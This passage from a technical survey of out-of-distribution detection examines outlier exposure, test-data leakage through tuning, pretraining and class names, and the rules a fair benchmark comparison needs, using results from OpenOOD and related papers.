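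OE can lower accuracy much more when familiar objects look different from the training images. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without OE, using TIN-597 as outliers and the same weight of 0.5. They repeated each kind of training three times. They then tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on images of the same classes from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10. OE lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10 points. It improved detection on most of the OOD datasets, but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits are so unlike the natural images used as outliers.

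This trade-off is bad for many uses. A camera that identifies animals should still recognise a dog in fog, and its mistakes on foggy dogs may harm users more than better detection of unfamiliar species helps them. The trade-off is more reasonable if new classes are dangerous and the system can pass doubtful images to a person.

The size of the loss may depend on which outliers are used. STL-10 and part of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as does TIN-597. A network could therefore have learned to treat anything that looks like an ImageNet photograph as an outlier, which would make it unsure about ImageNet's dogs too. This can't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, which come from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues blame the training objective, because it rewards high uncertainty over a large and varied set of images.

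*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes a single measure of detection and classification. At a given threshold, it counts an accepted image as a success if the classifier names its class correctly, and a rejected image as a success if the classifier would have been wrong. It then averages the share of successes over many thresholds. With MSP, OE with YFCC15M scored 0.623 and ordinary training scored 0.661, even though this measure doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting a foggy photo of a dog that the classifier would have called a cat.

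## How outside data can reveal the test

Leakage is information about the test OOD data that reaches a detector before the test, through training, tuning or pretraining. It can make a detector look better at finding unfamiliar data than it is, because some of the test data is no longer unfamiliar. The table lists five forms of leakage, roughly from most to least direct, with CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 as the example.

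| What reaches the detector | Example |
|---|---|
| Images from the OOD test dataset | Some CIFAR-10 images, used for training or tuning |
| Other images of the same classes | Photographs of dogs and ships from another dataset |
| Images of new classes from the same source | Other pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images |
| A large pretraining dataset | ImageNet-21k, with thousands of kinds of object |
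| Names of likely OOD classes | The words "dog" and "ship" |

Less direct information about the test can still have a large effect. On this pair, class names alone raised one model's AUROC by 25 points. Using such information can be legitimate, and a hospital that has examples of a common camera fault should train its detector on them. But it is unfair to compare that detector with one that had no examples.

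### Tuning on the test dataset

Many detectors have settings that researchers must choose. According to Zhang and colleagues, the papers that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector are among those that used samples from the test data to choose them. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same complaint about ODIN, and add that an earlier GAN method trained and tuned a new network for each OOD test set. They consider their own results not directly comparable with those of either method.

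In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues followed the procedure of the Mahalanobis paper, with a validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. Even if the tuning images are different from the test images, the developer still learns what kind of OOD image to expect.

Reversing the score of the PixelCNN++ detector described earlier improves detection on SVHN but worsens it on LSUN, so a developer with a few images from each dataset would reverse it only for SVHN. That one choice would raise the average AUROC on the two datasets from 46.1% to 80.3% without changing the model.

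For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using validation images from classes that are not in the test. The table shows the AUROC for the near and far groups.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| ODIN | 82.87% | 87.96% | 79.90% | 79.28% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20% | 89.72% | 58.69% | 69.39% |

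MSP has no settings to tune, yet it beat the other two detectors in seven of the eight comparisons. Their loss of test-set tuning can't fully explain this result, because OpenOOD v1.5 also leaves out the badly shrunken images on which ODIN had done so well. And in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, the Mahalanobis detector beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs without any OOD data for tuning.

Some information about the test remains available even in v1.5. The validation images for the CIFAR tests come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets comes from other Tiny ImageNet classes. A setting that suits the validation images may therefore suit that test set too.

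### A few known outliers

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, deliberately trained on a few images from the OOD dataset. They started with a large network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the network's features. It had 110 classes, the 100 from CIFAR-100 and the ten from CIFAR-10, with between 1 and 100 images for each CIFAR-10 class. The OOD score is the probability that remains after adding up the ID classes:

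$$S(x) = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{100} p_c(x)$$

With so few outliers, the classifier could do well by ignoring them, so Fort and colleagues repeated them during training until each class had about the same weight. With one image per CIFAR-10 class, each outlier appears 500 times, to match the 500 training images in each CIFAR-100 class.

The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, with and without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

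| CIFAR-10 images per class | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 3 | 93.25% | 99.16% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

The fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 96.23% with the Mahalanobis detector and no CIFAR-10 images. Adding ten images, one per class, cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. In the 2018 experiment, outlier exposure (OE) with a huge general collection raised AUROC on the same pair of datasets by only 0.3 points. The networks and methods were different, but the contrast suggests that a few images of the right classes can help more than a huge general collection.

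Fort and colleagues give two realistic uses for this method. A team might collect a few examples of known outliers to make a system safer, or add each newly discovered outlier to the training data when it retrains the model. Both are sensible, but the AUROC then measures how well the network recognises ten kinds of outlier it has already seen, not how well it would recognise a new kind.

### The same classes in the auxiliary data

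In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR datasets. The near-OOD group included Tiny ImageNet's test images, which were different photographs of the same 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first version, later acknowledged that this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

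OE did much worse than MSP, even though the overlap should have inflated the scores. UDG, in the table below, is designed to filter out ID images hidden among the outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 86.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
| OE | 76.4% | 75.2% | 63.7% | 71.0% |
| UDG | 91.9% | 93.4% | 75.8% | 67.7% |

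Yang and colleagues point out that the Tiny ImageNet training set is "not purely OOD". As described earlier, many of Tiny ImageNet's test images show CIFAR classes, and the training images probably do too. OE would then have trained a CIFAR-10 network to make low-confidence predictions on images of cats and dogs, which are among its own classes. On CIFAR-100, classification accuracy was 77.1% with ordinary training, 51.4% with OE and 77.2% with UDG.

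The auxiliary data contained the test classes, which should help the scores, but also the ID classes, which hurts them. Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data did not seem necessary, though they warned that the choice of outliers could greatly affect the results. In v1.5, where the outliers were chosen to exclude both groups of classes, OE had the highest near-OOD score of any method on both CIFAR datasets.

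### 80 Million Tiny Images

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images before using it for outlier exposure in 2018, but they kept the rest of the collection from which CIFAR-100 was drawn. The collection's web search for leopards would have found more than the 600 pictures in CIFAR-100, so other leopard pictures probably remained. A CIFAR-10 network trained with these outliers may have learned to reject leopards before it was tested on CIFAR-100.

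The shared source and the removal of exact copies are well documented, but the size of any advantage is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many outliers showed CIFAR-100 classes or how AUROC would change without them.

Near-identical copies of test images are unlikely to explain much of the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 outliers, about one in 1,600 of the images in the collection, worked almost as well as the whole collection. Even if the collection still contained a near-identical copy of each of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, a random sample of 50,000 would include only about six of those copies.

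A shared source is also not enough to produce a gain. Outlier Exposure (OE) helped much more when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-100 the out-of-distribution one than when the two were swapped, although the source was the same.

Tiny Images also has a legitimate advantage. The ID images and the outliers come from the same collection, so a network can't easily separate them by how they were collected or shrunk and has to learn from what they show. The main suspicion is therefore about the classes in the outliers. Researchers could test it by removing every image that shows a CIFAR-100 class, instead of only the images in CIFAR-100.

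A smaller set of 300,000 random tiny images comes close to this, because it leaves out images of the CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes. OE with these images still raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC over six OOD datasets by about five points, so most of the benefit of OE doesn't seem to depend on seeing the test classes. An average over six datasets can't show whether this is also true of CIFAR-100.

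### After the withdrawal

Researchers responded in different ways after MIT withdrew Tiny Images in 2020. *AUTO* (2023) still used the full collection, again without the CIFAR images. *DOS* (2023) used the set of 300,000 images and ImageNet-RC, a version of ImageNet with smaller images. Aathreya and Canavan left outlier-trained methods out of the experiments they would have had to reproduce, because the data were no longer available.

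OE still worked well without the full collection. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which mentions the withdrawal, reports averages over six OOD datasets. OE had an AUROC of 98.56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.52% for MSP, and 89.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.72%. But papers now use "OE on CIFAR-10" for experiments with several sets of outliers, so a difference between two papers' results may come from the outliers alone.

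Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597 as a replacement with no test classes in it:

1. They started with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.
2. They removed the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, because Tiny ImageNet is one of the test sets. This left 800.
3. They used WordNet to find classes related to those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and removed another 203. This left 597.

For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K as outliers, a set called ImageNet-800. They provided no outliers for ImageNet-1K, because images that don't overlap with the OOD test sets are hard to find and no method that trains on outliers had yet succeeded at that scale. Wan and colleagues still used TIN-597 and ImageNet-800 in 2026.

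### OE with the new outliers

The next table compares MSP after ordinary training with OE in OpenOOD v1.5.

| ID dataset | Near, MSP | Near, OE | Far, MSP | Far, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

OE helped more on the near group than on the far group for every ID dataset. On CIFAR-100, it added 8.0 points on the near group and 3.7 on the far group. In 2018, with Tiny Images as outliers, OE had shown the reverse pattern on CIFAR-100, with large gains on the far datasets and almost none on CIFAR-10, which is near.

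Zhang and colleagues attribute the new result to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. They conclude that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble the outliers. On the far group for CIFAR-100, several detectors that used no outliers did better than OE, including KNN at 82.40%.

The near-OOD score is a group average, so it doesn't show how much the explanation matters. A score of 88.30% could mean about 88% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, or about 77% on CIFAR-10 and almost 100% on Tiny ImageNet. The second possibility fits the explanation better, and it also fits the 75.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for OE on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. If it is correct, the score would be a poor measure of how OE handles most near-OOD images.

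TIN-597 has no classes in common with Tiny ImageNet, but both come from ImageNet, while the CIFAR images come from Tiny Images. A network could therefore learn to treat anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph as an outlier, whatever it shows. Replacing the older outliers removed a possible overlap in classes, but it also created this problem, because the older outliers came from the same collection as the ID data.

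The ImageNet-200 results are consistent with this suspicion. The ID images, the outliers and the SSB-hard test images all come from ImageNet, so a detector can't use the source to tell ID from OOD images. According to the per-dataset scores in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), OE raised AUROC by only 2.0 points on SSB-hard and 1.1 on NINCO, and lowered it on all three far datasets. This isn't proof, because ImageNet-200 also differs from the CIFAR datasets in other ways.

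Training on similar outliers doesn't guarantee a gain either. Zhang and colleagues trained three other methods with TIN-597 on CIFAR-100, and only MixOE scored higher than MSP on near-OOD detection, at 80.95% compared with 80.27%. UDG scored 78.02% and MCD scored 77.07%.

### Pretraining on a larger dataset

A network can also learn about the OOD classes before anyone chooses a dataset pair. Fort and colleagues reported that the best published AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 before 2021 was about 85%. Without using any CIFAR-10 images, they raised it to 96% by fine-tuning large networks that others had pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

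ImageNet-21k contains many of the things in CIFAR-10, such as dogs and cats, so a network pretrained on it has already seen the supposedly new classes, often with labels. Only the last stage of training leaves them out. This could make the two datasets easy to tell apart for the same reason that Long and colleagues' breed classifier was better at detecting unseen breeds. A network that has learned to tell dogs from wolves may keep that distinction in its features.

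Fort and colleagues' comparisons give some evidence on this. According to the paper, all the networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. BiT is a large convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor transformer-style attention.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
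| BiT, larger | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| Vision transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| Vision transformer, stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |

Pretraining on data that covers the classes is not enough for good detection. The smaller BiT network was pretrained on the same data as the vision transformer but did worse than the earlier record of 85%. The larger one classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the transformer, yet its AUROC was more than five points lower with Mahalanobis and eight points lower with MSP. The network's design evidently affects how much of the pretraining is useful for detection.

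The labels used in pretraining also matter. Fort and colleagues compared a transformer pretrained with labels to one pretrained without them, and stopped fine-tuning the first one early so that their accuracies would match. The transformer pretrained with labels still had a higher AUROC, by 4.3 points with Mahalanobis and 7.6 points with MSP. Learning the OOD classes during pretraining could explain this gap, but labels could also improve the features in general.

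None of these comparisons removes the CIFAR-10 classes from pretraining, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on seeing those classes. A direct test would be to pretrain one transformer on all of ImageNet-21k, a second without animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, and a third without an equal number of unrelated classes. The third would help show whether losing data matters more than losing those particular classes.

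Fort and colleagues also sorted images from the two CIFAR datasets themselves and estimated human performance at 96%. They consider their version of the task easier, because they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes. People already know what dogs and ships are. A detector that uses the same kind of knowledge can be very useful, but its score is not evidence that it would recognise something missing from its pretraining data.

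Their experiment with bacteria separates known and unknown classes better. The task is to classify short DNA sequences, and the benchmark splits the classes by year of discovery. The ten ID classes were discovered before 2011, the validation outliers from 2011 to 2016, and the test outliers after 2016. With the Mahalanobis detector, a transformer pretrained on DNA sequences and then fine-tuned reached an AUROC of 77.49%, compared with 64.75% for an earlier convolutional network.

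Even here, the pretraining data contained some outside information, because Fort and colleagues added the unlabelled validation data, which include the outliers from 2011 to 2016. The model was therefore pretrained on other unknown bacteria from the same benchmark, but on none of the test classes. This is a much weaker form of leakage than training on dogs before a test with dogs. When Fort and colleagues later trained on examples from the test classes, AUROC rose from 76.73% to 88.48%.

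### Vision-language models

The problem is harder to check for models that learn from images and text on the web. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned images. OpenOOD v1.5 requires auxiliary outliers and test images to have no classes in common, but Zhang and colleagues make an exception for the pretraining of CLIP and DINOv2, a large model that learns from images without labels.

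Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 with an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier of the same design. CLIP was substantially better on the far group but had no clear advantage on the near group, while DINOv2 was better on both. CLIP's training data must have included a great variety of objects, so wide exposure alone doesn't solve near-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues caution that few detectors worked with CLIP at the time, so better ones might make more use of what it had learned.

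Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that tests based on unseen classes no longer make sense for vision-language models. Most developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a class is new. Collecting very rare objects doesn't solve this, because a rare object may still be in the training data and may have little to do with practical use.

Lin and colleagues therefore define OOD data by how well a model is likely to have learned them. An object counts as OOD if it is present but unrelated to the main subject of the picture, or if it has an unusual form. To find such objects, they use models that score how well an image matches a description. If the models agree that an object is OOD, it goes into a hard group; if they disagree, it goes into an easier one. People then check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and the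 ten vision-language models they tested did noticeably worse on them than on ordinary images.

This avoids the need to know every class in the training data, but the benchmark measures whether a model answers correctly about familiar objects in difficult conditions, not whether a detector can flag an unfamiliar class. Its results therefore can't show how much pretraining contributes to the high scores on the CIFAR pairs. The selection method also favours objects that are difficult for image-text models, so some drop in performance comes from the selection itself, as with the grouping by difficulty in OpenOOD.

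### Class names

CLIP can use a few words in place of outlier images. It classifies an image by comparing it with a list of written labels, without training on the ID dataset. Fort and colleagues added the names of the OOD classes to the list, converted the similarities into probabilities, and used the total probability of the ID names to measure how normal the image was.

| Pair | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, OOD names added |
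|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 96.90% | 99.95% |

For SVHN, the only added label was the word "number". For the two CIFAR pairs, the names of the other dataset's classes raised AUROC to exactly the same value in both directions. This follows from the score. With both lists of names, the probabilities of the two groups add up to one:

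$$p_{\text{CIFAR-10}}(x) + p_{\text{CIFAR-100}}(x) = 1$$

An image that ranks high on one dataset's score ranks low on the other's, so swapping the ID and OOD datasets reverses both the labels and the scores and leaves AUROC unchanged. The asymmetry between the two CIFAR datasets disappears because the model only has to decide which of two known lists of classes an image belongs to, instead of detecting images outside a single list.

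Fort and colleagues suggest this method for when a developer knows the names of likely outliers but has no pictures of them. For example, a wildlife app for one country could include the names of common pets. The experiment with Fi-ImageNet-1k showed that the correct names help far more than a long list of guesses, so a test that supplies them is easier than one that makes the developer guess.

### Outliers generated from class names

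A text-to-image model can also turn class names into training images. Yoon and colleagues used one such model, Stable Diffusion, to make outliers for an ImageNet-200 classifier. They took the names of the new objects from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside the ID dataset. Their method, SONA, edits an ID image. For example, it can turn a barn into an airliner while keeping much of the background.

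Stable Diffusion normally makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. SONA adds some noise to the ID image, stopping at a random point, and then changes the direction of each step as the model removes the noise:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t) = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,(\Delta_{\text{ID}} + \Delta_{\text{N}} + \Delta_{\text{OOD}})$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $s$ sets the strength of the changes. $\Delta_{\text{ID}}$ removes the barn, $\Delta_{\text{N}}$ preserves the surroundings, and $\Delta_{\text{OOD}}$ adds the airliner. To find the barn, the method compares the noise estimates with and without the word "barn". It treats the parts that change most as the object and those that change least as the surroundings.

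The table compares this with other ways of training an ImageNet-200 classifier. DreamOOD also generates outliers from text but starts from random noise.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 83.34% | 90.13% |
| OE with real images from ImageNet-800 | 84.84% | 89.02% |
| DreamOOD | 80.62% | 92.29% |
| SONA | 88.38% | 95.87% |

OE and SONA draw on the same 800 classes, but SONA did better on both groups. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the shared backgrounds, which force the network to rely on the object. Their results support the idea that the editing matters. When they applied the change to the whole image instead of treating the object and its surroundings separately, the scores fell to 82.85% on the near group and 91.19% on the far group. SONA also uses a different OOD score and an extra training term, so the outliers don't account for the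 whole difference from OE. Without the extra term, SONA scored 87.19% and 94.52%.

Yoon and colleagues tried other sources to check how much the choice of names mattered. LAION is a very large collection of captioned images from the web.

| Source of the names | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-800, random | 88.38% | 95.87% |
| ImageNet-800, close to the ID classes | 88.38% | 94.60% |
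| ImageNet-800, far from the ID classes | 87.31% | 94.47% |
| LAION | 87.33% | 94.65% |

The scores differ by less than 1.5 points, so a lucky choice of names can't explain most of the gain. The 800 classes also don't include the SSB-hard categories, which come from outside ImageNet-1K.

Yoon and colleagues say that their method needs no additional datasets, which is true for someone who already has Stable Diffusion. But Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous number of captioned web images, which very likely show many of the objects in the test sets. Information about what an airliner looks like reaches the classifier through the generated pictures, even though the classifier never sees the original photographs.

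## What a fair comparison requires

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier with a second set of images, while many competing methods use only the ID data. Researchers disagree about whether to rank the two kinds of method together.

### The dispute

Supporters of a joint ranking can argue that the outliers are part of the method. Unlabelled photographs are cheap and available to developers, and a team that wants a safe system should use whatever works. A ranking without OE would then leave out one of the best options.

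Critics can argue that the score of a detector trained with auxiliary outliers measures the data as much as the method. Winkens and colleagues object that examples of OOD data "can be difficult to collect in practice". They also point out that the choice of OOD test data is subjective, because what counts as OOD depends on the task. If benchmark designers choose both the training outliers and the test images, a high score may only mean that the two resemble each other. The OOD inputs a deployed system receives may not resemble its training outliers, since nobody knows those inputs in advance.

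Winkens and colleagues overstate one part of this case when they say that their method, unlike OE, needs no data "from the outlier distribution". Hendrycks and colleagues trained with a collection separate from their test datasets, so the fairness of the comparison depends on how closely that collection resembled the test data.

### One ranking, several winners

The CIFAR-10 results in OpenOOD v1.5 show how much a comparison depends on its rules. The table gives the AUROC that Zhang and colleagues measured for the three leading methods, with the groups averaged in two ways. RotPred is the rotation prediction method described earlier. LogitNorm fixes the overall size of the raw outputs during training, which discourages overconfident predictions.

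| Method | Trains on outliers | Near | Far | Average, equal groups | Average, equal datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | Yes | 94.82% | 96.00% | 95.41% | 95.61% |
| RotPred | No | 92.68% | 96.62% | 94.65% | 95.31% |
| LogitNorm | No | 92.33% | 96.74% | 94.54% | 95.27% |

On CIFAR-10, OE ranks first on the near group and LogitNorm on the far group. If the ranking excludes methods that train on outliers, RotPred ranks first on the near group. If it also excludes methods that need special training, KNN ranks first on the near group with 90.64% and ViM on the far group with 93.48%. Five methods can therefore rank first, depending on the test group and which methods are included. Some of the margins are also tiny. LogitNorm leads RotPred by 0.12 points on the far group, where RotPred's standard deviation over three training runs is 0.18.

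A single overall score requires another choice, the weight $w$ of the near group:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{overall}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{near}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{far}}$$

Weighting the near and far groups equally gives $w = 1/2$. Averaging over all the datasets gives $w = 1/3$, because OpenOOD has two near datasets and four far ones for CIFAR-10. The far group then counts twice as much as the near group only because it contains more datasets.

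On CIFAR-10, OE has the highest overall score whether the average gives equal weight to the near and far groups or to each dataset. On CIFAR-100, the winner depends on the weighting. OE scored 88.30% on the near group and 81.41% on the far group, while RotPred scored 76.43% and 88.40%. OE therefore leads by 84.86% to 82.42% when the groups have equal weight, but RotPred leads by 84.41% to 83.71% when the datasets do. The two methods tie when the near group has a weight of about 37%.

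Neither weight is correct in general. Someone who agrees with Winkens and colleagues that near-OOD inputs are more common in practice should give the near group more than half the weight, while someone who mainly worries about broken cameras should give it less.

### One dataset can decide a group

The group averages also hide large differences between datasets. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) lists the OpenOOD results for each dataset, shown in the table as AUROC.

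| OOD dataset | CIFAR-10 as ID: MSP | LogitNorm | OE | CIFAR-100 as ID: MSP | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 87.19% | 90.95% | 90.54% | 78.47% | 76.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.87% | 93.70% | 99.11% | 82.07% | 99.89% |
| MNIST | 92.63% | 99.14% | 90.22% | 76.08% | 80.68% |
| SVHN | 91.46% | 98.25% | 99.60% | 78.42% | 84.37% |
| Textures | 89.89% | 94.77% | 97.58% | 77.32% | 82.18% |
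| Places365 | 88.92% | 94.79% | 96.58% | 79.22% | 78.39% |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, OE wins the near group only because of Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the other near dataset, LogitNorm is 0.4 points ahead, which is within the variation between runs. LogitNorm wins the far group only because of MNIST. Without it, OE would win that group by 97.9% to 95.9%.

The table also confirms the earlier suspicion about OE's near-OOD score on CIFAR-100. That score is the average of an almost perfect score on Tiny ImageNet and a score on CIFAR-10 that is 1.8 points below MSP's. A user who read only the average would expect OE to be a large improvement on unfamiliar objects in general, but in this test it was an improvement only on Tiny ImageNet.

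### Testing the arguments

Outliers are easy to download, but checking them can take considerable work. Zhang and colleagues had to remove related classes to build TIN-597 and, as described earlier, supplied no outliers for ImageNet-1K. The argument that outliers are easy to obtain is therefore strongest for a classifier with a few ordinary classes, and weaker for one that has a thousand classes or takes input from an unusual kind of sensor.

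One can test whether the score reflects the data or the method by keeping the data fixed and changing the method. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the four methods that Zhang and colleagues trained on TIN-597 had very different near-OOD scores. Most of the difference came from Tiny ImageNet, where the scores ranged from 78.75% to 99.89%. On CIFAR-10, all four methods scored between 75.15% and 78.17%, below MSP. OE's advantage over the other three came mostly from making fuller use of the resemblance between the outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

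The opposite test keeps the method fixed and changes the data. Mukhoti and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, and closer outliers gave better results. Both the method and the data affect the results, so a single score can't show how much each contributed.

Training outliers can improve OOD detection without matching real OOD inputs, which are unknown in advance. TIN-597 has no classes in common with SVHN, yet OE raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on SVHN by 8.1 points. It also raised AUROC on Textures by 7.7 points, but lowered it on MNIST by 2.4 points. The uncertainty about future inputs therefore doesn't justify rejecting outlier training altogether, though it is a good reason to distrust the size of a measured gain.

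Ranking detectors trained with and without auxiliary outliers together is reasonable for a developer who has similar outliers and expects inputs similar to the test data. For a researcher who wants to know which training method is better, a joint ranking mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the auxiliary data. Several rules can help separate these effects.

### Separate groups

Zhang and colleagues divide their main table into detectors that work on an ordinary classifier, training methods without outlier data, and training methods with it. They mark the best result in each group, which prevents a method from seeming better only because it had more images.

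A yes-or-no label for outlier training can still miss other uses of OOD data. RankOOD learns a typical order of the classes for each predicted class and flags images that break it. For example, an image classified as a cat might usually have "dog" as its second choice and "truck" near the bottom. Denipitiyage and colleagues, who proposed RankOOD, place it in the group without outliers because the classifier never trains on any.

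The final OOD score is a weighted sum over positions in the order, with weights fitted by linear regression to separate ID from OOD validation images. For the CIFAR datasets, the OOD validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, as does one of the near-OOD test sets. Fitting ten weights, the number used for CIFAR-10, can capture much less information about the outliers than training a whole network on them. Even so, "OOD data used only to fit the score" would be a more accurate label than "no outliers". Pretraining data need a label too, since a large model may have been pretrained on the test classes.

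### Disjoint classes

OpenOOD v1.5 requires training, validation and test outliers to come from different classes. This prevents direct overlap, but the outliers can still come from the same source. OE's 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet is consistent with the earlier suggestion that the network learned to reject anything that looks like an ImageNet photograph. A stricter rule would require different sources as well as different classes.

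Even that might not be enough, because a network could learn to reject anything that doesn't look like a CIFAR picture, which would help it detect photographs from many other collections. The best check in the table is the other CIFAR dataset, the only test dataset from the same source as the ID data. On it, OE gained 3.4 points when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset and lost 1.8 points when CIFAR-100 was.

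### The same outliers for every method

Outlier methods are easier to compare when they all train on the same outlier images. Zhang and colleagues used TIN-597 for this, but a single set of outliers may still suit one method better than another.

UDG, which filters out in-distribution images among the outliers, did much better than OE on the near group for CIFAR-10 in the first version of OpenOOD. In v1.5, with the cleaner TIN-597, OE beat UDG by 94.8% to 89.9%. The two versions differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that a filter is less useful when the data has already been cleaned.

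This rule also doesn't make methods that train on outliers comparable with the rest. For a fair comparison, researchers should train each method with and without the outliers where possible. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) provides most of this comparison for time series, sequences of measurements such as heart recordings. Its method, HyperTF, learns from both the signal and its frequencies.

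On near-OOD data with several measurements at each moment, HyperTF wrongly accepted 6.05% of OOD inputs when trained without outliers and 4.94% when trained with them, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs. With the same scoring rule, a simpler classifier trained to separate ID data from the same outliers wrongly accepted 13.27%. HyperTF did much better even without outliers, so its advantage can't come mainly from the extra data.

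### Several sets of outliers

Testing each method with several sets of outliers shows whether its result depends on a lucky choice of set. Suppose method A has an AUROC of 95% with one set and 85% with another, while method B has 91% with both. A paper that used only the first set would rank A higher. Across both sets, B has a higher average (91% versus 90%) and a higher minimum (91% versus 85%), so a cautious developer would choose B.

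Papers should therefore report the score for each auxiliary set, or at least the range. An average alone would make A and B look almost the same. The main drawback is the extra computation, because each new set requires retraining the network. The rule also fails if all the sets share a flaw, such as coming from the same source as a test dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying whether outliers less like the test data can still help, which would require sets with varying degrees of similarity to that data.

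### Outliers from the opposite group

Lunardi and colleagues went further by choosing training outliers that differ from the OOD test data. They used 158 datasets from two public archives, taking each in turn as the ID dataset. Near-OOD data came from the same kind of measurement as the ID data, such as another set of heart recordings, and far-OOD data came from other kinds, such as audio or motion. They trained with far outliers when testing on near-OOD data, and with near outliers when testing on far-OOD data.

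The table shows the percentage of OOD inputs that HyperTF accepted when it accepted 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The two archives differ in whether each series records one quantity or several.

| Archive | Near, no outliers | Near, trained with far outliers | Far, no outliers | Far, trained with near outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity (UCR) | 12.91% | 12.56% | 2.12% | 1.90% |
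| Several quantities (UEA) | 6.05% | 4.94% | 3.30% | 4.21% |

Outliers helped slightly in three of the four comparisons and made far-OOD detection worse on the UEA archive. These modest effects are a more believable estimate of what happens with an unexpected kind of input than OE's near-perfect score on Tiny ImageNet.

One weakness of the protocol is that the far outliers were much more numerous and varied than the near ones, so we can't tell from the comparison whether near outliers help less because they are near or because there are fewer of them. Variety seems to matter, since the error on far-OOD data in the UEA archive fell from 4.21% to 3.03% when Lunardi and colleagues added blended examples in the style of MixOE.

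The other weakness is that the near and far results come from different models. A deployed system has only one model, which must handle both kinds of input, and a sensible developer would train it with both kinds of outlier. The protocol measures how well the benefit of training on outliers transfers to a different kind of data, but not the best performance a developer could achieve.

An image benchmark could use the same rule. Mukhoti and colleagues came close to following its near-OOD half when they used images of house numbers as outliers, which raised AUROC on Tiny ImageNet by less than a point.

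### How recent work reports outliers

Zhang and colleagues maintain a public OpenOOD leaderboard and invite other researchers to add results. A shared program runs the tests, so every submission is tested on the same images with the same measures. But the program evaluates a network after training and can't check which images the network was trained on, so readers have to rely on what each submitter declares.

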